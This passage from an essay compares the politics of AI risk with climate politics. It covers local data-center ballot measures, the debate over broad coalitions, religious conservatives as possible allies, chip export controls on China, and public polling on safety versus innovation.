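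That could change as more data centers open. Loudoun County in Virginia already relies on them for a large share of its tax revenue, and its representatives have reason to protect them. Local limits may even help companies that built early. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* predicts that existing facilities will face less competition and perhaps charge higher rents.

Stopping a data center is also a weak remedy for AI risk. A ban in one town mostly moves construction to another, and a power cap does not regulate how safely a company tests its models. Only limits across much of the country would slow AI development noticeably. Sanders has cited the local votes as a reason for a national ban, which would turn a local land-use question into a federal one that divides the parties.

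### Should AI risk join other causes?

Campaigners disagree about whether to combine AI risk with worries over jobs, children, power bills and inequality. Those who favour a broad coalition argue that fear of extinction attracts too few people. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says larger protests will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. He thinks AI safety can match the industry's money only by allying with groups that have power of their own.

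*Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a campaigner, draws the same lesson from climate change. Activists spent years emphasizing temperature targets and scientific consensus, although arguments about effects on daily life persuaded more people. The essay cites an Anthropic survey in which 64% of respondents worried about job losses and 27% about AI escaping human control.

The commentator Anton Leicht fears that such a coalition would become an "omnicause" and neglect catastrophic risk. Politicians could satisfy it with child safety laws and a pause on data centers, without regulating frontier models. He also thinks the movement could waste its best assets, its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. A broad coalition could also lose Republican support, as the Green New Deal did.

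Mother Jones' story on the ballot measures shows how this could happen. It links the campaign against data centers to the struggle against environmental racism, with good reason in Memphis, where Black-led groups fought pollution from an xAI facility. It also quotes the head of Oil Change Action, a climate group, who called the votes a rejection of Trump's "fossil fuel giveaways" and "illegal and immoral wars". Some Republicans who voted against a data center would not want their votes interpreted this way.

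Each side is right about some of the proposed additions. Republicans already sponsor legislation to protect children and keep power bills down, so adding these goals may broaden support for AI safety without tying it to one party. Inequality and environmental justice divide the parties more, and in one climate experiment, social justice measures lowered conservatives' support without raising liberals'. But Leicht's concern applies even to the popular additions, because a larger coalition can still pass a law that does little to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

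Religious conservatives could be important allies on AI risk, as climate campaigners once hoped they would be on climate. In 2023 the Southern Baptist Convention adopted a resolution calling for human dignity to guide AI development. In May 2025 Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, two evangelical pastors who had supported Trump, wrote to him supporting AI development but warning against building uncontrollable machines smarter than people. That month Pope Leo XIV said he had chosen his name partly because of AI, since Leo XIII had written about workers during the Industrial Revolution.

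These leaders have some advantages over the evangelicals who campaigned on climate change. AI raises questions about human dignity, which churches already see as their concern, and fewer of their members associate it with environmentalists or abortion-rights donors. But the pastors who signed the 2006 climate statement were prominent too, and evangelicals' belief in warming still fell along with other Republicans'. Statements from religious leaders may do more to help politicians who already want safety rules than to change how churchgoers think about AI.

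### Would regulation help China?

Opponents of climate treaties argued that limits on American emissions would send factories to China and India. The AI version of this argument is more serious, because an AI lead could bring military power as well as profits. A country that pauses alone may also find it hard to catch up.

The strength of the argument depends on the remedy. Publishing a safety plan or reporting an incident takes a frontier developer little time, so neither is likely to decide a race, but a long pause by American companies alone could. If the main danger is losing control of AI, building it first offers no protection unless the winner uses the lead to make it safe.

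*Notes from the other existential risk* suggests that climate campaigners misjudged China, which refused binding targets for years and contributed to the collapse of the 2009 Copenhagen summit, but now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels. The essay also suggests that American AI companies may find talk of an arms race convenient for avoiding rules. But the solar example offers limited reassurance about AI, because China could profit from selling panels without giving anything up. Slowing AI would require a sacrifice, and other countries would need a way to check that China was making it.

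Restricting chip exports avoids this problem because it slows Chinese developers without slowing American ones. That also makes it popular in both parties. Johnson and his Democratic counterpart, Hakeem Jeffries, both want chip restrictions in the annual defence bill. The latest draft of the AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them.

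The Trump administration has weakened its own argument that safety rules would help China. According to Lau and colleagues, by May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Republicans who criticize those approvals can demand stricter controls on AI without sounding like Democrats.

Most Americans do not seem to put speed first. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked roughly 14,000 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulations. People chose regulations aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, and Americans were among those who preferred safety most strongly. Left-right ideology made no clear difference across the seven countries combined, though there could still be a gap within the United States.

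Americans were less sure about international cooperation and showed no clear preference between national and international rules. The experiment covered AI in workplaces, policing and war rather than catastrophic risk, and it did not link the proposals to either party. Climate policies also polled well before people knew which party backed them. Senators could object to an actual AI treaty with China on the grounds that Americans would bear the cost while China kept developing AI, much as they objected to Kyoto.
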